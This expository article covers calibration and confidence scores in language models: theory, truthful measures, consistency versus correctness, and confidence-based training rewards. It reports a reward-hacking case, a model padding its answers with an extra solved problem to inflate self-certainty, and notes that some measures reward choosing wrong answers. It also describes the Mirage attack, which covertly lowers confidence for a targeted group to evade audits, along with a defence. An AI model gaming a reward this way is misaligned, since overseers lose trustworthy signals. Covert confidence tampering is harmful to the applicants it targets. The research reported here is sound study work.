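| Always 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, so it has a better expected calibration error (ECE) than the cautious forecast, but it is far less useful because it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

A person who always forecasts 50% still has to know that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can do without even that. Each day, the forecaster announces a probability of rain and then learns whether it rained. Let $n_t(p)$ be the number of times the forecaster has announced $p$ by day $t$, and $\rho_t(p)$ the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is

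$$C_t = \sum_p \frac{n_t(p)}{t}\,\bigl(\rho_t(p) - p\bigr)^2$$

which is the ECE with squared gaps. The theorem states that there is a randomised forecasting rule such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every sequence of outcomes,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \Pr(C_t < \varepsilon) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

The probability comes from the forecaster's own random choices. The rule uses only past outcomes and past forecasts. It works even against an opponent who knows the rule, has seen every earlier forecast and controls the weather, as long as the opponent chooses today's weather before seeing today's forecast.

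The forecaster has to randomise. If the rule were fixed, the opponent could work out today's forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then differ from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

The proof treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to keep the calibration score low and an opponent, called Nature, tries to make it high. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster can choose only from the forecasts 0, $1/k$, $2/k$ and so on up to 1. Each side then has a finite number of strategies, so the minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every randomised strategy Nature could use, the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

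A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could compute the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest multiple of $1/k$. The true chance would always be within $1/k$ of the forecast, and over a long run the observed frequencies would be close to the forecasts, giving an expected calibration score of at most $1/k$. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can guarantee the same bound without knowing Nature's strategy. A larger $k$ lowers the bound but requires more days.

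The vendor could use such a rule only if it learned which answers were right. A firm that checks few of the answers it accepts gives the vendor little of this information, but the firm also has little evidence for testing calibration.

Stricter tests, such as checking calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days that follow rain, do not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers every test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days. If such a test has probability $1-\varepsilon$ of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some randomised rule that uses no knowledge of the weather has at least the same probability of passing on every sequence. The theorem does not limit how much computation the rule needs, so a test may still exclude ignorant forecasters with limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra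 devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers.

### Measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may have a reason to hide them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses blocks of three days. The chance of rain is 50% on the first day of each block, 0% on the second and 100% on the third, and an honest forecaster announces these probabilities. Over 100 blocks, the number of rainy first days typically differs from 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster has a small calibration error.

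A strategic forecaster, who also announces 50% on the first day, can remove it. If the first day is rainy, the forecaster announces 50% again on the second day, which is certain to be dry. If the first day is dry, the forecaster announces 50% again on the third day, which is certain to be rainy. Each block then has two forecasts of 50%, one for a rainy day and one for a dry day.

| Average over 100 blocks | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
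|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.013 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The vendor could do something similar. Suppose it has given 200 answers a score of 0.90, but only 170 of them (85%) were right. It can then give the same score to 100 easy answers that it knows are right. Now 270 of the 300 answers (90%) are right, and the score looks perfectly calibrated to the firm.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that the ECE and the other common calibration measures they examined all reward misreporting in some cases. They call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives at least approximately the lowest expected error. Their own measure averages the error over random selections of about half the days. The strategic forecaster tries to offset a rainy first day with a false forecast on a dry one, but many selections include only one of the two days. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's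 expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster submits all the forecasts before learning any outcomes, as when a model scores a fixed batch of answers. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) describe the first such measure in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. It picks a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and divides the forecasts into those above and below it. Within each group, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. The error is the sum of the two squares, divided by the square of the number of forecasts and averaged over all cut-offs. If the outcomes are independent, with true probabilities $p_t$ and reports $r_t$, the expected square for a group $B$ is

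$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t \in B}(r_t - y_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr] = \Bigl(\sum_{t \in B}(r_t - p_t)\Bigr)^2 + \sum_{t \in B} p_t(1-p_t)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Honest reports make the first term zero. The second term, added over both groups, has the same total however the forecasts are divided, so moving a forecast from one group to the other gains nothing. The ECE lacks this property. A forecaster who reports 50% for everything puts all the forecasts in one bin, where chance errors cancel out.

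Language models choose the answer as well as the score, which gives them another way to reduce their measured error. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events can stop being truthful when applied to a model's confidence in its own top answer. For an answer with a chance $q$ of being right, the unavoidable part of the error is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance but only 0.16 for one with a 20% chance, so a model can reduce its error by choosing a worse answer, and training on such a measure could produce models that deliberately answer wrongly. The paper's correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers, which changes the quantity to $q(1-q) + (1-q) = 1 - q^2$, which is lowest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues' reward includes a correctness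 term for the same reason.

Lu and colleagues also found that truthful measures gave more stable rankings when they compared versions of image classifiers. With the usual measure, changing only the number of bins could reverse the conclusion about whether better classifiers were also better calibrated. They caution that this stability requires models that are already close to calibrated, which language models often are not after reinforcement learning.

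If a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, no useful calibration measure can remove every incentive to misreport. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* for any measure that, given enough forecasts, separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. The problem comes from rare runs of luck, such as 20 fair coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of about one in a million. After such a run, an honest forecaster looks badly miscalibrated and may gain by announcing 50% for later flips that are certain to be heads. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the possible gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

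Decisions based on thresholds create a further conflict, because a tiny change in a score can reverse them. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that no reasonable calibration measure can both limit the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts and reward honesty in every situation. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, as they probably do in most real applications.

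### What proper scoring rules rescue

Even a perfectly truthful calibration measure does not reward knowledge. Under the measure by Hartline and colleagues, a forecaster who always reports the average rate has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, just as an expert does.

Defenders of confidence scores can reply that nobody has to rely on calibration alone. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score also reward informative forecasts. Where it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0. In the three-day blocks, misreporting doubles the Brier score. This is a good reply when a developer is training a model or comparing two models on the same questions, because ignorance and strategic misreporting both worsen the score.

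The reply is weaker when there is only one forecaster to judge. A Brier score of 0.25 is poor if it rains every second day, but it is the best anyone can expect for fair coin flips. Foster and Vohra point out that proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters, but validating a single forecaster requires knowing how unpredictable the events are. A firm with one vendor could therefore have a second model score the same claims.

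A scoring rule also has to outweigh whatever else the forecaster gains, as the vendor's small exaggeration showed. If the vendor pays $\lambda$ dollars per unit of Brier loss and earns $g$ dollars for each answer that passes the threshold, raising a score by $\delta$ above the true chance pays whenever

$$\delta < \sqrt{g/\lambda}$$

With the earlier charge of 1 dollar and gain of 1 cent, the limit is 0.10, so the vendor profits from raising an answer's score to the threshold of 0.92 if its true chance of being right is above 0.82. To reduce the limit to 0.01, the firm would have to charge 100 dollars per unit. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected Brier loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so even an honest vendor would pay an average of 9 dollars for each one. The firm would have to raise its fees to cover this, and would save little compared with a 10-dollar review. If it checked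 only one answer in 20, the charge would have to rise to 2,000 dollars per unit on the answers it checked.

### Who gains from moving a score

Several parties may gain from moving a score. A model in training may gain if its reward depends on its confidence. A loan applicant may change the details that affect a risk score without becoming more likely to repay. Outsiders may also gain, because text they write can shift the confidence a model states. The operator, the company that runs the model, has the most control over the score and can gain by raising or lowering it.

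Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) study an operator of this kind in *Confidential Guardian*. They imagine a lender whose model predicts whether applicants will repay. When the model's confidence is low, the lender sends the applicant for further review instead of deciding automatically, which is a normal precaution. A dishonest lender could deliberately lower the model's confidence for a group it does not want to serve. Those applicants would face long reviews or demanding requirements, and many would give up, so regulators would see few outright refusals.

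The researchers built such an attack and named it Mirage. It retrains a finished model in two ways at once. For people outside the chosen group, training continues as usual. For people in the group, training pulls the model's probabilities towards an almost even split that still favours the right answer. With $C$ possible answers, the target probability for the right one is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

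where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the operator chooses. For a loan model with two outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target is 0.60. The model still predicts correctly that an applicant will repay, but with only 60% confidence. The lender keeps its accurate predictions, and an audit of accuracy finds nothing wrong.

The researchers tested the attack on several datasets. In the loan data, the group consisted of applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan.

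| Prediction task | Group with lowered confidence | Group's share of the data | Overall accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in the targeted confidence bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Young applicants with low credit scores, as above | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
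| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object in an image | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests. In the loan data, the group was so small that even after the attack the ECE was 0.029, which would pass as good calibration. The tampering was easier to see in the bin where the attack had placed the group's scores, because confidence and accuracy differed there by 11 percentage points. In the willow test, a group that makes up 1% of the images could not have raised the ECE by 0.12 on its own, so the retraining probably also disturbed the scores of other images, and a more careful attack might be harder to detect.

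The defence named in the paper's title checks each bin separately. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes, and the lender commits to one model, which it cannot later swap. The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that the scores for these cases came from that model and that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed but not how it works. The check on the gap is necessary because Rabanser and colleagues prove that an operator can always build the altered confidence into the model itself, so a proof that the model computed its scores correctly would not detect the change.

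For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the model that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images. Large language models have far more parameters than either, so the method in its present form would probably be too slow for them.

A failed check does not prove dishonesty, because models can become miscalibrated by accident. The check can also miss dishonesty. It compares averages within each bin, so a group with scores that are too low could escape notice if the same bin held enough people with scores that are too high. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should also test that group separately, using reference data that includes enough of its members. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted group from the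 reference data, the attack became much harder to detect. The auditor therefore has to anticipate which people an operator might want to turn away.

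## The view that confidence measures consistency rather than correctness

A lender that runs an attack like Mirage changes its confidence scores on purpose, but supporters of a third view argue that a score can fail to match correctness even without tampering. They think the score reflects something that usually goes with correctness, such as how reliably a model gives the same answer. When a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers are consistent but wrong.

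### A mistake that a model repeats

Suppose a user asks a model which planet is closest to Earth on average. The correct answer is Mercury, but many people would say Venus because it comes nearer to Earth than any other planet does. A model that has learned this misconception might answer "Venus" in 19 of 20 samples and "Mercury" in one. The self-consistency of "Venus" is then 0.95, even though the answer is wrong. Drawing 200 samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "Venus". Sequence likelihood has the same weakness, since the model gives the word "Venus" a high probability.

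Such a score can still be well calibrated. If a model has a self-consistency of 0.95 on each of 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, its ECE is zero. But like score A in the earlier example, these scores don't show which 50 answers are wrong. If the next 1,000 questions involve more misconceptions, the model might get only 800 right while its scores stay at 0.95. The claims firm would not notice unless it graded some of the new answers.

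### What models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy

Self-consistency measures repetition by definition, so its failure here is expected. The third view is the broader claim that scores meant to measure correctness also end up measuring consistency. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. They trained each model to predict its own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it.

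The questions covered academic subjects (about 12,000), medicine (about 121,000) and arithmetic (120,000). The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and with ten options, which made five question sets in all. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability of each option. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_j$, they defined consistency as

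$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct. With four options, a model that puts 95% on one option and 5% on another has a consistency of 0.86. Its accuracy is 0.95 if the first option is correct and 0.05 if the second one is.

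The researchers added a small number of trainable weights and a probe to each model, and trained these to predict the original model's accuracy. They assigned whole topics to either training or testing. Among the medical questions, for example, ophthalmology appeared only in the test. The arithmetic topics were much more similar to each other. The test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, while training included one-digit addition and multiplication by larger numbers.

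Before training, the models' verbal confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test topics, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's score and accuracy was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from replacing verbal confidence with a probe.

Yax and colleagues subtracted the trained score's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that the score correlates more strongly with accuracy.

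| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | Held-out topics from the same set | −0.12 |
| Academic or medical | All five sets | −0.13 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B shows both patterns. Its trained score correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on arithmetic, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 on medicine. The medical scores formed a U when plotted against accuracy. They were high for questions the model reliably got right, lower in between, and high again for many questions it reliably got wrong. The score never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

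For each question, the researchers then compared the score's distance from accuracy with its distance from consistency. The less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the score was to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

On the academic and medical sets, the trained score first followed consistency on both training and test questions. With further training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on the test topics. On arithmetic, it followed consistency only briefly before switching to accuracy on both training and test questions.

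The probe could have simply picked up the option probabilities, which the model computes from the same final layer, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The score still followed consistency on the academic and medical sets. On arithmetic, where it had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, the difference fell from +0.27 to +0.02.

Yax and colleagues attribute this to the information available to a model. A model can detect how concentrated its answers are on any question, but it can learn how often it is right only on the kinds of question it has trained on. It may therefore be unable to tell a firmly held false belief from a true one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* fits this account, as it found that training makes a model's confidence reports draw on its uncertainty about its answer.

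These results support only a moderate version of the third view. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, on medical topics outside the training data, is still useful. All the models were small, and none of them reasoned before answering. The claims firm could expect a trained score to work well on familiar types of claim. On a new type, the score would probably show when the model was unsure, but not when it was confident but wrong.

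### Why consistency is often a good guide

Defenders of confidence scores can reply that most wrong answers, unlike the one about Venus, vary from sample to sample. A model that doesn't know a minor poet's date of birth, for example, will usually guess, and its guesses will differ. If the most common date appears in 3 of 20 samples, the self-consistency is 0.15, which is low enough to indicate that the date may be wrong.

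Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why consistency should match accuracy in base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of existing text and have had no later training as assistants. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence score.

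Their argument rests on the loss that base models minimise in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text. Take all the questions on which a model gives its most common answer a probability $c$, and suppose that this answer is right in a share $a$ of them. If the model changes $c$ and rescales its other answers to fit, the part of the average loss that changes is

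$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

The loss is lowest when $c = a$. If $c$ is 0.7 but $a$ is only 0.6, the loss is 0.696, and lowering $c$ to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.673. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, if the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer.

The experiments tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to school-level problems was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. This fits the theory, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

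The argument applies to averages over questions like those in the training data, so a model can still be consistently wrong about Venus if enough of its other consistent answers are right. It also applies only to training that minimises this loss, and chatbot developers usually add other kinds of training.

### How training on human preferences raises confidence

One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If people prefer confident wording, the language model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

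OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the effect widely known. It plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this later training, and calibration was clearly worse afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that such training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

Reward models explain part of this. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same answers and found that every reward model it tested gave higher rewards to the versions with high scores, by varying amounts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which reward models gave plain statements higher rewards than emphatic ones and hedged statements negative rewards. In these cases, raising the score earns more reward during training, so they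 also support the second view.

Preference training can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes earlier research on "preference collapse", in which training pushes a model towards one favoured answer and away from alternatives that may be correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much less well calibrated. DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, where training on example answers gave calibrated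 confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO pushed the scores towards extremes.

Like preference training, training on example answers can harm calibration, at least in the multilingual test reported in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026).

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the combined effect of all later training on six pairs of models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. When confidence was taken from the option probabilities, the average ECE rose from 0.06 for the base models to 0.22 for the finished chatbots, while accuracy rose by about five points. When confidence was stated as a percentage, it rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Both of these stated-confidence ECE figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options of each question, three of which were wrong.

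That result conflicts with a 2023 study, cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, in which stated percentages became better calibrated after RLHF while token probabilities became less well calibrated. The effect of RLHF on verbal confidence therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the researcher asks for it.

The finished chatbots also gave higher confidence scores to an answer that appeared as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the model's message to the user's, the stated confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points. Moving the answer did not change whether it was correct, so the drop can only reflect who appeared to have given it.

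### How a model arrives at a verbal confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) shows that verbal confidence reflects more than token probabilities, so it could add information to them. The researchers worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states they could read and change. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the model's verbal confidence, while its internal state at the first token after its answer explained 38%.

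The model forms this state before it reaches the request for a confidence score. To test whether the state affects the score, the researchers copied it from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying the state at the next token had no such effect. The model therefore appears to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, and to use the stored result when asked for a score.

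Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tests what the stored evaluation represents. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice with an AUROC 0.16 higher than it predicted correctness.

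Such a gap could arise even if the score does measure correctness, provided the model keeps every answer that scores above some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence explained by token probabilities, which predicted correctness better in the four models that did not reason first. The remainder still predicted the model's choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. In the four reasoning models, verbal confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests. Token probabilities are a poorer basis for comparison in those models, because the models' uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

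A model's tendency to stick with an answer is close to consistency, and it can preserve a mistake. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model was confident in its own wrong answer but much less confident when the researchers substituted the correct one. They traced the inflated score to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting these lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in one small model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in another, though a lower ECE alone would not help the firm find the errors.

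Models do contain some information about correctness. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that correlated with accuracy at 0.80 and was almost independent of the pattern that determined verbal confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models that stated close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8.

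A model can reject the answer it considered most likely. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of trivia questions correctly and then judged its own answers. It accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 errors and about 15 correct answers. This is evidence against a version of the third view in which a model can only endorse its first choice. But a model may give its most likely answer in only some samples, so the errors it caught may mostly have been answers it would not have given consistently.

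### Whether a score can catch consistent errors

The first and third views imply different results for questions to which a model always gives the same answer. If a confidence score can stand in for correctness, it should still be higher for the right answers to these questions than for the wrong ones. If it measures only consistency, it should distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

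Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples for each trivia or science question and called an error consistent if all 15 matched the model's main answer in meaning. They then measured how well several scores separated right answers from consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy, a relative of self-consistency, measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning.

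| Score | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy was almost inevitable, because an error that appears in every sample already has the best possible consistency score, and right answers can hardly rank above it. The probes' AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar questions means that the model's internal state contains some evidence of correctness that is missing from repeated samples, which counts against the strict form of the third view. But the probes had trained on graded examples of consistent errors, which a firm would first have to collect. The comparison also left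 out verbal confidence, the score that most users of commercial models can get.

Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Choosing a model for its consistency could even be harmful. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes than others with similar medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

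A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Of the errors that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B made consistently, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also made only 9.6% consistently. A firm that checks one model's answers with another could therefore catch many errors that the first model always repeats. It would still miss misconceptions that both models have learned, possibly including the one about Venus.

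## What happens when confidence becomes a training reward

A second model can help the claims firm find errors, but the first model will keep making them until somebody trains it further. Because most questions have no answer key to train on, some researchers have rewarded models for being confident in their answers. Others have used questions with known answers and rewarded models for stating a confidence that matches their accuracy.

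The three views predict different results from rewarding confidence. If a confidence score can stand in for correctness, rewarding it should raise accuracy for as long as right answers keep scoring higher than wrong ones. A proper scoring rule should also lead the model to report its actual confidence when the answers are known. If a score becomes unreliable once there is something to gain by manipulating it, the reward should keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall, and even a proper scoring rule may be open to gaming. If confidence measures consistency, rewarding it should make a model repeat its favourite answers more often, which would raise accuracy on questions where the favourite is right and lower it on the rest.

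### Self-certainty and entropy

Two of the measures that researchers use as rewards take in every token the model could have written next, as well as the one it chose. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over all possible tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, it is

$$-\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{K}\log\bigl(K\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

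where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. The entropy reward averages the entropy that Yax and colleagues used to define consistency, with the sign reversed so that a narrow spread earns more:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{K} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The table gives both for a single position and an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
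|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 | −0.02 |

The entropy reward cannot rise above zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit. Neither formula refers to the right answer.

### Why rewarding confidence can raise accuracy

The effect is easiest to see with a third reward, majority voting, which turns self-consistency into a grade. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally uses questions whose answers a program can check.) Training often includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour.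 If the favourite answer has probability $p$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives it a new probability $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the model's favourite answer by the same factor. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. A real update makes only part of this change, but the favourite's probability still approaches 100% as long as the favourite stays the same and each update makes some progress. Researchers call this sharpening. When He and colleagues trained a model on single mathematics problems, one favourite answer rose from 6.6% to 99.0% of the samples in 50 updates.

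Sharpening raises accuracy if the model's favourite answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time on each of 100 questions. On questions where the favourite is wrong, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time. The table shows what complete sharpening does if the favourite is right on 60 of the questions, and if it is right on 30.

| | Favourite right on 60 | Favourite right on 30 |
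|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer, before and after | 44%, 60% | 32%, 30% |
| Confidence in the favourite, before and after | 0.60, 1.00 | 0.60, 1.00 |
| ECE of that confidence, before and after | 0, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |

In the first column, training improves the model's accuracy but makes its confidence score useless for filtering out wrong answers. Rewarding confidence worked because the score was perfectly calibrated at the start. After training, every answer would pass the claims firm's threshold of 0.92, including the 40 wrong ones. Sharpening can raise a single answer's accuracy only to that of the original model's majority vote.

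To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces habits, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is the logarithm of the length-normalised sequence likelihood. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, as the third view predicts.

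### Early gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that trains a model using its own self-certainty as the reward. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with seven answers to each. For comparison, they also trained models with rewards for correct answers or for matching the majority answer.

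| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting what code does) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models trained on self-certainty scored within about three points of those trained with the answer key in mathematics and did better on code, which none of these models had practised. After ten updates, the model trained on self-certainty had already reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. Accuracy rose more slowly with the answer key but kept rising.

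Some of this improvement has little to do with mathematics. The smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, largely because it stopped answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

How the training uses the score made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Intuitor stayed stable because it uses self-certainty only to compare answers within a group. If $u_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\bar{u}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, the weight on that answer is

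$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \bar{u}}{s}$$

If every score in the group rises by the same amount, the weights stay the same, so training does not reward a model for making all its answers look more certain. Direct maximisation does, because any change that makes the probabilities more lopsided increases the objective.

The choice of scorer mattered too. Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current version of the model, so the scorer changes during training. Another experiment used the original model as a fixed scorer. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answers. The easy extra text raised the average certainty, but answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This is a clear case of gaming and supports the second view, although it did not happen with the updated scorer in the same test.

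Entropy rewards also produced early gains. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions. For every set except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. To find out how much of the improvement came from formatting, such as putting the final answer in a box, the researchers also trained models with a reward for the correct format alone. They also tried random rewards on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

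| Questions | Before training | Random rewards | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
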